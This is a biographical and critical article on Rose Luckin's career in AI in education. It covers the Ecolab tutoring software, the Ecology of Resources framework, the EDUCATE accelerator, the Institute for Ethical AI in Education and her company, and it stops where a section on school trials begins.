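# Rose Luckin: career and work on AI in education

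## Education, university posts and honours

Rosemary (Rose) Luckin is a British researcher who has worked on artificial intelligence in education since the 1990s. She is Professor Emerita of Learner Centred Design at University College London (UCL) and chief executive of Educate Ventures Research, a training, research and consultancy company she founded in 2020. After a first career in a high-street bank, she entered the University of Sussex in 1990 as a mature student. By the time she left for London in 2006, she was a pro-vice-chancellor.

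Schools and governments want advice on AI largely because of generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. ChatGPT brought it to public attention in late 2022. The British government now plans to introduce AI tutoring by 2027 and spend £23 million on a testbed for educational technology, according to the programme for Westminster Insight's *AI in Schools and Colleges Digital Conference*, chaired by Luckin.

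In Talking Teachers' *Rose Luckin* (2024), an Australian podcast interview, Luckin said a key question from educators is how they can know whether a particular use of AI will be effective. She can draw on decades of academic research, some of it her own. But most of that research predates generative AI, as she said, and in late 2024 she did not think there was a clear evidence base for the newer tools. Much of what she can offer a head teacher who asks about ChatGPT is therefore her long experience of how people learn with software and what a teacher can realistically do with it in a classroom.

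According to two short biographies, Cambridge University Press' *Professor Rose Luckin* and Southbank Centre's *Rose Luckin*, she has advised governments and industry for over 30 years. She was a doctoral student 30 years ago, so the figure seems to fit her time in the field better than her time as an adviser.

### Schooling and a first career in banking

Luckin failed the eleven-plus, the exam that decided which kind of secondary school a child would attend, although people around her expected her to pass. She describes the school she went to instead as very poor, and in her early teens she became a school refuser. A sports teacher told her that she could be good at something besides running. She changed schools, worked hard to catch up, passed her O-levels (the exams that GCSEs later replaced) and took her A-levels at the school she would have attended if she had passed the eleven-plus.

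She gave this account to Rudolph, Grünert and Tan in *Exploring the future of learning and the relationship between human intelligence and AI* (2024), adding that the disruption had a large effect on her research interests. She made that judgement in hindsight, but the connection isn't hard to see, since the eleven-plus measured what a child could do alone on one day and her doctorate, decades later, was about what a child can do with help.

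Luckin had the grades for university but went to work in a bank. She asked to study for the associateship of the Chartered Institute of Bankers, the profession's own qualification, which surprised her employers a little because she was the only woman taking the exam in her regional branch. The bank supported her anyway. She spent a day at a further-education college every other week and did the rest of her studying around her full-time job. She finished among the top 20 candidates in the UK and received a medal for it.

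Luckin left full-time banking in the early 1980s and took up part-time teaching, starting with a correspondence college called Rapid Results College. She marked work that students sent by post and returned it with comments. The college then promoted her to writing the course texts. She had to structure the teaching of a whole subject on paper and choose which other resources to recommend, without being able to watch students use the texts. She told Rudolph and colleagues that this job strongly influenced her later research.

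She also taught at her local further-education college, at first the banking subjects she knew. The college then asked her to teach twelve adults with special educational needs to use a computer, though she had no training in teaching such students. One student did not recognise that the letter he pressed on the keyboard was the same as the letter on the screen. She also taught briefly in a secondary school, with a very challenging group of teenagers, and doesn't think she was very good at it. She has since been a governor of both primary and secondary schools, according to downes.ca's *A beginner's guide to Professor Rose Luckin*.

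### Sussex, 1990 to 2006

While Luckin was away from banking, the more interesting work moved from regional branches to central offices, and she decided to take a degree instead of going back. Sussex was the only university within reach. She applied for economics, the subject closest to her qualification, and then found in the prospectus a course in artificial intelligence and computer science, which she had never heard of. She bought some of the recommended books, including Douglas Hofstadter's *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), a long and difficult book on minds, mathematics and self-reference. She loved it, and put the course on her application form to see what would happen.

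Luckin was turned down for economics but accepted for AI. The man who turned her down thought her banking qualification meant she would not come to economics fresh. He was vice-chancellor, the head of the university, by the time she joined its senior management, and she says she never let him forget the rejection.

Luckin was in her thirties when she started the course. She was one of two women on it, and the only one after the other left. Students learned programming and theoretical computer science as well as psychology, philosophy and linguistics, because much of AI in 1990 was debate about what intelligence is. Luckin had already taught, and in the Talking Teachers interview she said that she looked at computer science from an educator's point of view from the start. She thinks this matters more than having found the course by chance.

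She took a first-class degree and stayed for a PhD. Her doctoral project produced Ecolab, software for teaching children ecology, and explored the zone of proximal development, the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's term for what a learner can do with help from a more able partner but not yet alone. Sources give slightly different dates. Rudolph and colleagues date the doctorate to 1994–1997, while *Professor Rose Luckin*, her CV of May 2024, lists 1995–1998 for her time as a PhD student and research fellow together. A year as a research fellow after the thesis would explain the later end date, but not the later start.

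Luckin was on the Sussex faculty, her first faculty post, from 1998 to 2006. In 2002 and 2003 she was director of undergraduate studies for science and technology, and led a university-wide review of the undergraduate science curriculum. She became pro-vice-chancellor in 2003, five years after joining the faculty, which was a fast rise for someone who had begun her degree in her thirties. In that post, which she held until 2006, she was one of the vice-chancellor's deputies and was responsible for teaching and learning. According to her CV, she also directed the Human Centred Technology research group, which she co-founded, during the same three years.

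Asked about bias against women in AI, Luckin told Rudolph and colleagues that she had certainly met obstacles, both as a woman and as an older woman. She could not say how much of the bad behaviour early on was about her sex and how much was about her doing well quickly in a competitive profession. In later years, she said, more of the difficulty came from other women than from men. She responded by collaborating as widely as she could, and gave this as the reason so many of her publications have many names on them, a habit that universities do not always reward. Of the more than forty recent publications she selects in her CV, only two are by her alone.

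### The London and UCL Knowledge Labs

In 2006 Luckin, who had a degree in AI and a background in teaching, moved to the London Knowledge Lab, a research centre in Bloomsbury. The Institute of Education and Birkbeck, two colleges of the University of London, had founded it in 2004, mostly with a £6 million public grant. The lab brought together more than fifty researchers from the social sciences and computer science. They worked on software that supports learning, on the effects of digital technology on education, work and culture, and on methods for studying those effects.

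The lab's name and ownership then changed. The Institute of Education merged with UCL in December 2014, and in February 2016 the Institute and Birkbeck announced the end of their partnership. Each kept a lab of its own, and the Institute's became the UCL Knowledge Lab. Luckin's CV therefore lists "University College London 2006 – present", although the college that hired her was not yet part of UCL. These changes also account for some imprecise dating elsewhere. In 2024, Rudolph and colleagues credited her with over two decades at the UCL Knowledge Lab, but she had then been at the lab and its predecessor for about eighteen years, only eight of them after the split. From 2011 to 2015, she sat on the strategy group of the Institute's director.

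Her chair was in learner-centred design, an approach to making educational technology that starts from the learner's needs and circumstances and involves learners and teachers in the work. A common alternative in edtech is to start from what a new technology can do and then look for a use for it in the classroom. According to the publisher's text for her inaugural lecture at the Institute, reproduced by the bookseller AbeBooks, learners can increasingly decide how, where and with whom they learn, but existing ways of developing technology do not yet help them take full advantage of this. In the lecture, she proposed a model of the learner's context as a basis for doing better. Routledge's *Rose Luckin* describes the practical side as "participatory methods" for developing and evaluating learning technology.

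Luckin draws on her time as a schoolteacher to explain why this matters. She told Rudolph and colleagues that a teacher trying to control a difficult class and support it at the same time needs dependable software and has no use for something not quite finished. A developer who tests a prototype only with willing volunteers may never learn this. Involving teachers early is the point of the method, although it is slow and Luckin is frank that it takes patience on all sides.

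Luckin had become professor emerita, the title universities give retired professors, by May 2024, but no exact date has been published. Her CV from that month uses "Professor Emeritus", and the June 2024 programme for IGPP's conference *The Future of AI in Learning and Education* lists her as Emeritus Professor of Learner Centred Design. Rudolph and colleagues still introduced her as the holder of the chair in March 2024, so the change may have come that spring, but it could have been earlier because interviewers often work from old biographies. "Professor Luckin" is still correct, since emeritus professors keep the title "Professor". Bylines from 2026 that call her simply Professor of Learner Centred Design at UCL are out of date.

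### Honours and offices

Luckin's first major award after the move was an Advanced Fellowship from the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), the public body that funds British research in those fields. The fellowship, a competitive grant for a researcher's own programme of work, ran from 2007 to 2012. It funded her research on scaffolding, which is temporary help that is adjusted to the learner and withdrawn as the learner improves. It began a year after she gave up the pro-vice-chancellorship and presumably helped her return to research after three years of university management.

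In 2017 Luckin was named on the Seldon List, a *Sunday Times* ranking of the 20 most influential people in British education. Her CV entry for the list includes the label "Dr Who of AI". The list is evidence of her reputation, though not from a complete stranger to her work, since it bears the surname of Sir Anthony Seldon, the historian and former headmaster with whom she founded the Institute for Ethical AI in Education in 2018. That year she also held an International Francqui Chair. The Francqui Foundation, a Belgian body that supports research and higher education, uses these chairs to bring scholars from abroad to Belgian universities, so this one recognises academic standing.

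In 2023 Luckin was one of three people to receive the Impact Award of the International Society for Technology in Education (ISTE), an American nonprofit. ISTE gives the award to people who improve learning for all students and bring about change across a whole education system (ISTE, 2023). In her CV, Luckin calls it ISTE's top award and says she was the first person from outside North America to receive it.

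Luckin won the Outstanding Achievement Award at the Bett Awards in 2025. Bett is a large edtech exhibition in Britain, and its organisers run the awards with BESA, the trade association for educational suppliers, to celebrate creativity and innovation in educational technology, according to BESA (2025). Avallain (2025), an edtech company with Luckin on its advisory board, congratulated her. Lancashire Business View's *Edufuturists Awards 2025* (2025) reported that she also won an Outstanding Achievement Award that year from a separate scheme, the Edufuturists Awards.

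Luckin most recently became a Commander of the Order of the British Empire (CBE), the rank below dame and above OBE, in the King's Birthday Honours, published by the British government on 12 June 2026. The *Birthday Honours List 2026 PM List Transparency Data* (2026) names her as "Professor Rosemary Helen Luckin" and gives the citation "For services to Education". It lists her as Professor of Learner Centred Design at the UCL Knowledge Lab, although she had begun calling herself emeritus two years earlier. Other academics in the same list appear as emeritus or emerita, so this looks like an old job title that nobody corrected rather than a sign that she had returned to the chair.

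Luckin has also held office in her field's main learned society, the International Artificial Intelligence in Education Society, which runs the field's annual research conference. The undated biography in Press Warehouse's *Rosemary Luckin* lists her as its president. A later conference biography, *Rose Luckin*, lists her as a former president and the current treasurer. Her CV of May 2024 lists neither office among her current roles, so she may have stopped being treasurer by then. The roles it does list include president of the Self-Managed Learning Centre in Brighton and advisory work for Cambridge University Press and Assessment.

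## The Ecolab software and the Ecology of Resources framework

### Vygotsky's idea and its gaps

Vygotsky introduced the zone of proximal development in post-revolutionary Russia to challenge school tests, which measured only what a child could already do alone. Two children with the same score may differ widely in what they can do with help, and he wrote that the child with the larger zone will do much better in school.

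The idea is hard to turn into software because Vygotsky left open what kind of help to give and when. In their retrospective on the project, *Reflections on the Ecolab and the Zone of Proximal Development* (2015), Luckin and Benedict du Boulay cite these gaps as one reason they started it. Du Boulay was Luckin's collaborator at Sussex, and the two were still publishing together in 2022.

In *Learning Contexts as Ecologies of Resources* (2005), Luckin traces the term "scaffolding" to David Wood, Jerome Bruner and Gail Ross, who used it in 1976 for the help that gets a learner from recognising a solution to producing one. A human tutor can adjust that help intuitively, but in a program it has to be set in measured amounts that can be increased or decreased.

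Luckin coined two terms to make the idea usable. The zone of available assistance is everything in a learner's world that could help. The zone of proximal adjustment is the selection from it that suits the learner at a given moment. A large supply of help is no use without the right selection, which can work even when the supply is poor. A "more able partner", usually a teacher or another child, makes the selection, and Luckin wanted to know whether a computer could do it.

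### How Ecolab worked

Ecolab gave a child a simulated ecology laboratory and the goal of finding out which organisms could live together and form a food web. The child chose animals and plants, put them into the laboratory and used menu commands to make them act, such as telling a sparrowhawk to eat a thrush. If the action was possible, it happened and the child could see the effects. If it wasn't, most versions of the program guided the child towards a change that would make it work.

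The child could view her laboratory as a picture, a textbook-style diagram of links, or a bar chart of each living organism's energy. The simulation had four phases of complexity. In the first, one organism ate another. The second allowed food chains, and the last two allowed whole webs. The child picked her own first activity and could start with the hardest phase. After that, the full version of the program made the decisions.

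Ecolab used a map of the ecology curriculum, with a separate point for each rule or concept. At each point, the program stored two numerical estimates for every child: how well the child could manage that rule or concept alone, and how much help the child would need to succeed at it, which conventional tests don't measure. The program revised both estimates after each action, using only what the child did on screen and no questionnaires or classroom observations.

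The program offered five levels of help, and its activities had three levels of difficulty. If a child could say what eats a snail but kept failing to build a food chain, the program could give her more specific help, set an easier version of the activity or move her back to a simpler phase. It based its next estimate partly on the levels of help and difficulty she then used.

### What the evaluation found

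*Ecolab* (Luckin and du Boulay, 1999) compared three versions of the software, all with the same simulation. The children took a test before and after using the software in a school classroom, and it logged what they did.

| Version | How it set the amount of help | Who made the final choice | Where it did best |
|---|---|---|---|
| VIS, after Vygotsky | From the running estimates for each child | The program | Highest average gain overall |
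| WIS, after David Wood | Less help after a success, more after a failure | The child, following a suggestion | Highest gain among high-ability children |
| NIS, "no theory" | No help beyond the simulation | The child | Highest gain among low-ability children |

The 1999 paper gives the children's ages as 10 and 11, while the retrospective gives them as 8 to 10. The 1999 paper is probably right, since it was written at the time. The retrospective cautions that the number of children was small but doesn't give a figure.

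The full version therefore did best on average, but not among children at either end of the ability range. According to the logs, low-ability children using the version without help stayed in a small part of the simulation and repeated the same actions many times. They may have learned by rehearsal, which the full version didn't allow. Luckin and du Boulay suggest that the Wood version's advice left high-ability children more in control.

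Both explanations are plausible, but they came after the results, and the study was too small to settle them. Dividing the children by version and then by ability left so few in each group that one child's bad day could change the average. The Wood version also used a simpler rule than the full version and left the final decision to the child, so either difference could explain a better result. And because every child used Ecolab, the comparison can show which kind of help worked best within the software, but not whether the software worked better than an ordinary lesson on food chains.

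In 1999 Luckin and du Boulay wrote that the evaluation "demonstrates the efficacy of the design framework". Sixteen years later, they wrote more cautiously that challenging activities with appropriate support could improve test scores, "which may indicate learning". The later wording fits the evidence better. They also doubted whether before-and-after scores were the right measure. If good help makes children learn faster, an evaluation should also record how long each child takes to reach a set standard.

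### Ecolab II and later versions

The next version, Ecolab II, was designed to keep what had worked for each group. Luckin and Hammerton noted in *Getting to Know Me* (2002) that less able learners are especially bad at choosing suitably hard tasks and at seeking help. Ecolab II therefore supported metacognition, the management of one's own learning. A child who kept failing without requesting help saw the prompt "Why not ask for more help?" The program stored a third number for how aware the child seemed of her own needs, and displayed a map of the curriculum showing how much help she had used at each point.

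This time the less able children gained most. Luckin and du Boulay take that as a sign that such children respond well to challenging tasks with effective support. They may be right, but children who start with low scores also have more room to improve. One group in the study used Ecolab II without the metacognitive prompts, and the retrospective doesn't include results for that group's less able children, so it is hard to attribute the gains to the prompts.

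The retrospective also reports that, in both programs, children who worked in more than one phase and completed an above-average number of actions were far more likely to make above-average gains. The odds ratio was 12.4 for the original Ecolab and 11.4 for Ecolab II. The retrospective describes these figures as "times more likely", which overstates them, because odds are not probabilities. If 80% of the busier children and 25% of the rest had made above-average gains, the odds ratio would be 12, but the busier children would be only about three times as likely to make them. The direction of cause is also uncertain. Stretching children may help them learn, or children who are learning quickly may get through more of the program.

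Other researchers, several of them working with Luckin or du Boulay, used Ecolab to study motivation. Genaro Rebolledo-Mendez built M-Ecolab, which estimated a child's effort, confidence and independence and used these estimates to decide how to encourage her. In a comparison in the Philippines, delight tended to last in children using M-Ecolab, while absorption in the task tended to last in those using the original Ecolab. Neither program could relieve boredom or frustration once it had set in. Another study found that children who cared most about performing well tended to choose the more specific clues, and moved on sooner if a clue didn't work at once. Children who cared more about mastering the subject made more use of the food-web diagram, which was the best view for that task.

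Luckin and du Boulay acknowledge the software's limits. Covering a small piece of the science curriculum took a great deal of work, which was acceptable for a research tool but would not be for a commercial product. For later versions they moved the activities into a separate booklet, hoping that teachers would write their own, but no teachers did. They had also designed Ecolab for one child working alone, with no role for a teacher or parent as the more able partner. By 2015 they considered such a closed system dated because most learners could reach the internet and other people.

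### Context as a learner's interactions

The Ecology of Resources applies the two Ecolab zones to the rest of a learner's life. Luckin set out a first version at Sussex in 2005 and the full one in *Re-designing Learning Contexts* (2010). She wrote the book to correct technology developers' neglect of the learner's wider context.

Luckin defines a learner's context as the whole set of interactions that person has with the world, and each learner has only one. Two children at the same desk have different contexts because, for example, only one may have an older sister who explains fractions. People often use "context" for a place someone enters and leaves, such as an office, a car or an online course, but Luckin told Rudolph and colleagues that she sees those as environments.

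This follows from her reading of Vygotsky, who held that learning begins between people before it becomes something a person can do alone. If so, a child's earlier dealings with people and tools are part of how the child learns now, wherever the child is. Luckin also had a practical reason, because definitions of context varied widely between disciplines and she wanted one that technology designers could use.

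*More than a game* (Luckin and Clark, 2011) gives the clearest short account of the Ecology of Resources framework. The framework puts the learner, who has her own history, at the centre of three categories of resources: knowledge and skills, tools and people, and environment. Each resource has a filter, which is whatever shapes the learner's access to it.

Luckin and Clark use the example of a child doing an arithmetic worksheet with a classmate. Arithmetic is the knowledge, the worksheet and classmate are the tools and people, and the classroom is the environment. The teacher who wrote the worksheet filtered the arithmetic by choosing which parts the child meets. Classroom rules filter how the two children can talk. Filters such as a well-chosen worksheet are often useful, but the timetable is a harmful filter if it ends the lesson just as the child begins to understand.

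A resource's category depends on the role it plays at the time. A worksheet on the classroom wall is a tool while the children are working on it and part of the environment once they have stopped.

Designers use the model in three phases. First, they list the resources, filters and possible more able partners, with the learner's help. Then they look at how these affect one another and where they don't meet the learner's needs. Finally, they decide what to change and what scaffolding to add, with or without new technology.

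### HOMEWORK as a worked example

Two research councils and the Department of Trade and Industry funded HOMEWORK, a £700,000 project on maths for children aged five to seven. Luckin's CV describes it as an interactive-television application, but *Using Mobile Technology to Create Flexible Learning Contexts* (Luckin, du Boulay and colleagues, 2005) reports on a version with an interactive whiteboard in the classroom and tablet computers that children took home.

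Their analysis used the first version of the framework, which listed a curriculum beside knowledge and an "organisation" beside each location. These entries do much the same work as the later filters, so the project fits the 2010 model easily:

| Resource | In HOMEWORK | What filtered it |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and skills | Early maths | The National Curriculum and the teacher's choice of activities |
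| Tools | Tablet, whiteboard, counting sticks | The teacher's control in class; the family's at home |
| People | Teacher, classmates, family | Parents' free time and what they knew about lessons |
| Environment | Classroom and home | The school timetable and the family's evening |

The team studied homes before designing the software for them. Thirty-seven family members kept diaries of when they were available and how keen they felt, and 12 sets of parents gave interviews. The best time for homework was the hour after school, and parents' energy fell after seven in the evening. Written work always happened at a table. All the parents wanted to help, but they didn't know enough about what their children were doing in class or how the school taught it. They thought teachers were too busy to approach unless something was wrong.

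The main obstacle was therefore a filter, because the children had willing helpers at home who lacked the information to help well. More maths exercises would not have changed that. The team gave the tablet a home screen with sections called "This week at school", "This week at home" and "My history". Every family in the first trial opened the school section and at least one of its activities. The home section was used by 93% of families and the history by 75%, though few of those who looked at the history launched anything from it. One parent in a later, longer study said there was "more of a flow" between schoolwork and homework.

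Luckin and colleagues conclude that the continuity came from matching the tasks at home to those at school, and that a portable device would not have been enough. That seems right, and is useful to anyone buying tablets for a school. But the evidence is about use and enjoyment, and the paper does not report whether the children got better at maths. The families also had the tablets only for the length of the study, when a new device is most attractive.

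The project also changed the software's role. Ecolab had chosen what help to give the child. After seeing how much homes varied, even within a small area and a single socio-economic group, the HOMEWORK team argued that technology should help people find ways to adapt their resources to the child instead of adapting itself.

### Other uses, criticism and funding

The same 2005 paper applied the framework to pupils aged 13 to 16 who measured carbon monoxide in the streets around their schools. Only the pupil carrying the sensor could see its screen. When that pupil was shy or distracted, the rest of the group had no readings to discuss. The team recommended larger screens, audio displays and prompts for the adult in charge. The framework led the researchers to chart who said what, and where, alongside the gas readings, though an ordinary usability test might also have found the screen problem.

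Luckin and Clark used the 2010 version at a learning centre in south-east England where learners aged 11 to 16 plan their own studies. This was probably the Self-Managed Learning Centre, where Luckin later became president. The learners had plenty of technology but struggled to connect it with what they were learning. Over five rounds, they and the researchers designed a card game for planning how to use their devices on a trip to the London Planetarium. On the trip, they photographed a 4.5-billion-year-old meteorite and found a filter nobody had listed, which was that the building didn't allow photography but had no signs saying so. The learners and their mentors thought the game was useful. Luckin, Wilma Clark and Joshua Underwood later applied the framework to language learners in *Putting the Ecology of Resources Design Framework to Use*.

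Luckin herself criticized the framework in 2005, calling it "still relatively abstract" and noting that it said little about a learner's emotions and motivation. The 2010 version is more specific, with filters and design steps, but these case studies come from her own collaborations and have no comparison group. They show that designers can use the framework and that it produces useful findings. It is still an open question whether a team using it would build better technology than an equally careful team that simply interviewed families and teachers. The method is also slow, since one card game took five rounds of design, which is a lot to ask of a small company.

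Public research money gave her the time. One of the larger grants paid for SCARLET (Scaffolding Rich Learning Experiences through Technology), the project behind her EPSRC fellowship. These are the main awards from this line of work and the research that followed, as listed in Luckin's CV:

| Project | Years | Award |
|---|---|---|
| HOMEWORK | undated | £700,000 |
| Platform grant for the Human Centred Technology group at Sussex | undated | £395,653 |
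| VeSEL (Village e-Science for Life) | 2006–2009 | £450,000 |
| SCARLET | 2007–2012 | £758,092 |
| E-Goals, on learners' goals and metacognitive scaffolding | 2008–2009 | £53,346 |
| Taking on the Teenagers, on saving energy | 2010–2013 | £1,238,643, of which £233,282 to her lab |
| NEXT-TELL, on teaching and learning | 2010–2014 | €8,176,135, of which €536,480 to her lab |
| PELARS, on data from practical learning | 2014–2017 | €3.8 million, of which €614,000 to the Institute of Education |
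| Playing Out with the Internet of Things, for children under nine | 2017–2020 | £840,000 |

The CV names her as principal investigator on all nine. For NEXT-TELL, where her lab received less than 7% of the money, this probably means she led the London team. The list leaves out EDUCATE, which was a development programme for edtech companies and had different aims.

### Returning to the framework

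In 2024 Luckin told Rudolph and colleagues that she was revisiting the 2010 framework because AI had become far better at detecting the features of context she had tried to identify in the book. Ecolab could record only what a child did with its menus. Newer systems can collect data on many more of a learner's interactions as they happen. Luckin was considering how her account of context might guide the design of AI.

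More data would help with the first phase of the method, which lists the resources a learner can draw on. But designers would again have to choose between giving information about context to teachers and learners, as Luckin preferred in 2005, and building devices that respond to it themselves. The HOMEWORK team got its most useful findings, that parents were tired after 7 p.m. and reluctant to bother the teacher, by asking the parents. An AI system could learn this without asking only by monitoring the family's evenings, which many parents would reasonably refuse.

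## EDUCATE, the Institute for Ethical AI in Education and her company

Ecolab remained a research tool. Schools bought their technology from companies, few of which had much contact with researchers like Luckin. In January 2012, or 2013 by another of her accounts, she brought together large and small technology companies and educators from different sectors, and asked them why education was not making better use of technology.

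They concluded there was a "really big disconnect", as Luckin recalled in *Exploring the future of learning*. Some researchers built tools that never became commercial products, and others studied products already on sale but rarely spoke to the people who made them. Companies didn't know whom to approach in a university, and teachers were at the mercy of both groups.

### *Decoding Learning*

Around the same time, the innovation foundation Nesta commissioned the London Knowledge Lab and the University of Nottingham to review the same problem. State schools had spent £487 million on computing equipment and services in 2009–10, but in *Decoding Learning* (2012), Luckin, Bligh and colleagues found no radical improvement in learning or attainment.

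The team collected more than 1,000 research publications and over 300 informal sources, such as teachers' blogs, and picked out 210 examples of innovation. Teachers, researchers, company representatives and policymakers then ranked 150 of them. Each expert compared about 30 pairs of innovations and chose the better one in each pair. The ranking is therefore informed opinion about what looked promising, not a measure of how much children learned.

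The team's main conclusion was that no technology improves learning by itself, because the effect depends on how people use it. They would say only "It depends" if asked whether games help learning. They sorted the evidence by eight kinds of learning, such as practising, making things and learning with others, and used the Ecology of Resources to describe what else a class needs for a technology to work.

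Three years later, only 39 of the 150 innovations were still in active use, according to Cukurova, Luckin and colleagues in *EDUCATE* (2018). They used the figure to argue that new educational technology changes too fast for traditional evaluation. The figure also suggests that products shortlisted by experts may not last.

### The golden triangle and its funding

Luckin responded to the disconnect with the "golden triangle", her name for planned collaboration between edtech developers, researchers and educators. The "gold" is the evidence that the three groups produce together. According to Clark-Wilson, Moeini and colleagues (2021) in *Supporting small and medium-sized enterprises in the educational technology sector*, she started with small companies because other organisations already connected academics with teachers, and start-ups, unlike large companies, usually could not pay for research.

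Luckin spent several years looking for the money for EDUCATE. She applied to the European Regional Development Fund, which aimed to connect universities with small businesses. A few months after she learned her bid had succeeded, Britain voted to leave the EU, and she had to wait for the political consequences to settle. EDUCATE started in 2017. Her CV lists the EU award as £4.5 million, running to 2022. UCL, Nesta, the trade association BESA and the start-up platform F6S also contributed.

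Luckin's closest collaborator was Mutlu Cukurova, a learning-technology researcher at UCL who co-wrote more than half of the recent publications selected in her CV. Alison Clark-Wilson, who specialises in technology for teaching mathematics, led EDUCATE's research strategy from 2017 to 2019. Kristen Weatherby, who had worked at Microsoft and the OECD, was another regular co-author. Anissa Moeini wrote her doctoral thesis on what enables an edtech company to use research, and concluded that a company needed to take part as a team.

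### What a company did on EDUCATE

To join EDUCATE, a company needed a working first version of a product with an educational goal, and one or two people with time to attend. Participants received at least 12 hours of research training and mentoring over six months.

A company began by stating what learners should gain from its product. It then drew up a logic model, a diagram that links what goes into a product and what its users do to the intended results. Clark-Wilson and colleagues report that many companies found this painful because it made them think hard about unexamined assumptions. Finally, the company chose a research question and planned how to collect evidence on it.

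One participant, Lyrical Kombat, was developing text battles in which young people rework hip-hop lyrics and poetry, with the aim of connecting them to Shakespeare. Its founder proposed to study whether skill at detecting rhymes predicts skill at writing them, a small question but a useful one to answer before paying for a full product.

Freeformers, which trains companies' employees, already had many users and could attempt a more ambitious study. It planned to survey 81 of them before, during and after a course, along with colleagues who weren't taking it. A comparison group gives better evidence than customer testimonials, although employees who take a course may differ from those who don't. Cukurova and colleagues, who included someone from each company, describe the plans for these studies but report no results.

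The programme matched the type of evidence to the product's stage of development. A company with only an idea should read existing research, one with a prototype should run quick tests, and one with a mature product may need a controlled trial. Cukurova and colleagues thought it might be futile to certify emerging products based on such trials, because the products keep changing. This makes sense for a prototype, but a head teacher choosing between two finished reading programs needs to know whether either one improves reading, which only a fair comparison can show.

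EDUCATE gave companies a mark called an "EdWard" for completing a research proposal, and a second for carrying out and reporting the research. A company could earn the first mark before testing anything, and a school might easily misread it as a sign that the product worked. The academics advised on the studies but didn't conduct them. This taught founders to do research themselves, as intended, but it also left each company judging its own product.

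### What EDUCATE achieved

The programme worked with 252 London companies in 12 cohorts between 2017 and 2019. BESA's *The State of Evidence in EdTech 2023* (2023) put the total at over 300. Luckin gave the total as over 360 in March 2024, and as over 390 small businesses in an undated interview on the podcast Pondering AI. The highest figure probably includes companies that worked with her company after the original cohorts. Clark-Wilson and colleagues estimated that Britain had about 1,200 edtech companies, so even the lowest figure is a substantial share of the industry.

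The programme's own team wrote the published evaluation, which is mostly about how to run such a programme. The first companies attended four two-hour classes pitched at master's level and struggled to apply the material to their businesses, so the team rewrote the course around practical exercises and real cases. The team had also tried to find each company an academic who specialised in its subject, but this took too long as numbers grew, so general research mentors took over. The last two cohorts took the course as a three-day "bootcamp".

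Clark-Wilson and colleagues reported early signs that companies understood research better and collected evidence more systematically, and wrote that the programme's impacts were "still being researched and reported". This does not show that children learned more. To find out, someone would have to compare the products of EDUCATE companies with those of similar companies that had not taken part.

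In *Exploring the future of learning*, Luckin said that EDUCATE never built relationships with educators as deep as those it had with companies. Teachers were so busy that the team struggled to reach them. The programme mostly told them what was available, and she didn't think it had led to the close working relationships she had hoped for.

The programme's design probably contributed. The EU money was for connecting universities with small businesses, and a company could join without a partner school. Luckin now recommends that teachers first help design a product and try it where little is at stake, then use it in ordinary lessons only once it is dependable. This would suit teachers better, but someone would still have to pay for their time.

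### The Institute for Ethical AI in Education

Luckin founded the institute with Anthony Seldon, then vice-chancellor of the University of Buckingham, and Priya Lakhani, founder of the edtech company Century Tech. It was based at Buckingham and opened on 18 October 2018. At the launch, Seldon warned, "We are sleepwalking into the biggest danger that young people have faced", according to the University of Buckingham's *UK’s First Institute for Ethical AI in Education Launches at Speakers’ House* (2018). Tes, a magazine for teachers, reported that the founders wanted to end the "wild west" of AI in education.

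Luckin's own explanation is that many people were working on the ethics of AI and of data, but nobody was paying attention to education. She considers education a special case because it involves vulnerable people and because society wants everyone to use it for as much of their lives as possible, whereas people hope to need as little medicine as they can. She also feared that one scandal would turn the public against AI in education and deprive learners of its benefits.

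The institute's funding came from Microsoft, the publishers McGraw Hill and Pearson, the private-school group Nord Anglia Education, and a grant from John Fairbairn at the Esmée Fairbairn Foundation, according to the University of Buckingham's *The Institute for Ethical AI in Education*. Lord Tim Clement-Jones chaired the institute and Tom Moule ran it day to day. Its 2020 consultation included expert interviews, eight roundtables (three of them for young people) and an online summit of over 200 experts.

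The result was the Institute for Ethical AI in Education's *The Ethical Framework for AI in Education*, published in 2021. It has nine objectives, each with a checklist for the people who choose and use AI in schools, colleges and other places of learning. The institute addressed buyers because they have the final say over which products learners use. If enough of them insisted on the same information, suppliers who couldn't provide it would lose sales. These are some of the main requirements:

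| Issue | What a school should do | What it should insist on from a supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Name the educational goal before buying, and decide how to measure success | An explanation of how the product meets the goal, and regular reviews |
| Fairness | Reduce differences in its learners' access to technology | Details of the steps taken against bias |
| Autonomy | Never penalise a learner for something a system has only predicted | Confirmation that the design doesn't coerce learners or encourage addiction |
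| Privacy | Justify any surveillance, and keep some spaces free of assessment | Proof that any health data is necessary and benefits learners |
| Oversight | Protect teachers' authority and train them to question AI | A justification for any compromise between accuracy and explainability |
| Design | Teach learners about AI and its ethics | Evidence that learners and educators were consulted |

These are good questions, and a school with no AI expert could ask them now, but judging the answers is harder. A supplier can send ten pages on bias in its training data, and a primary head may have no way to tell whether they are any good. Luckin said in 2024 that an explanation is only transparent to a reader who knows enough to follow it, which is one reason she wants educators to learn the basics of AI.

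The framework was also voluntary. The institute urged all suppliers to comply by September 2021, but it had closed by then. Its founders and chair had planned for it to run for two and a half years, and it closed on schedule after publishing the framework. It therefore could not check whether suppliers complied or revise the checklist when ChatGPT appeared in late 2022.

### Educate Ventures Research

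Luckin founded EVR in 2020, while EDUCATE was still running. The following year she described the accelerator's move towards becoming a commercial business as one of its successes. EVR sells training, certification and consultancy on AI and on measuring impact. Its clients and partners have included edtech companies, education ministries, international school groups, schools, universities and corporate training departments. Luckin told Pondering AI that a small company can develop a course or agree a partnership much faster than a university.

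EVR advises schools to start with an educational problem and then ask whether AI could help. The school runs a small test to find out what equipment and staff training it needs, and only then moves on to a pilot. It uses what it learns from each round in its wider plans.

In 2024 EVR published *Beyond the Hype*, which drew on self-assessments that about 256 schools completed between February and May that year, and on two other surveys. Luckin told Talking Teachers that 30% of the institutions completing EVR's self-assessment had an AI policy. Those with a policy were more likely to have clear goals for AI, a method for choosing which tools to pilot and an awareness of bias. Independent schools were well ahead of state schools.

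As Luckin pointed out, the schools that respond to such a survey are the ones already interested in AI, so the share of all schools with a policy in early 2024 was probably below 30%. The link between policies and good practice does not prove that writing a policy helps, though it may, because a well-organised school is likely to have both. EVR also has a commercial interest in the finding, since it sells training and advice to schools that want to be better prepared.

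### Two school trials

Luckin (2026) presented two trials from the Shape the Future Coalition in *Beyond pattern matching*, a talk at the Cambridge Schools Conference that July. A deputy head led each trial.

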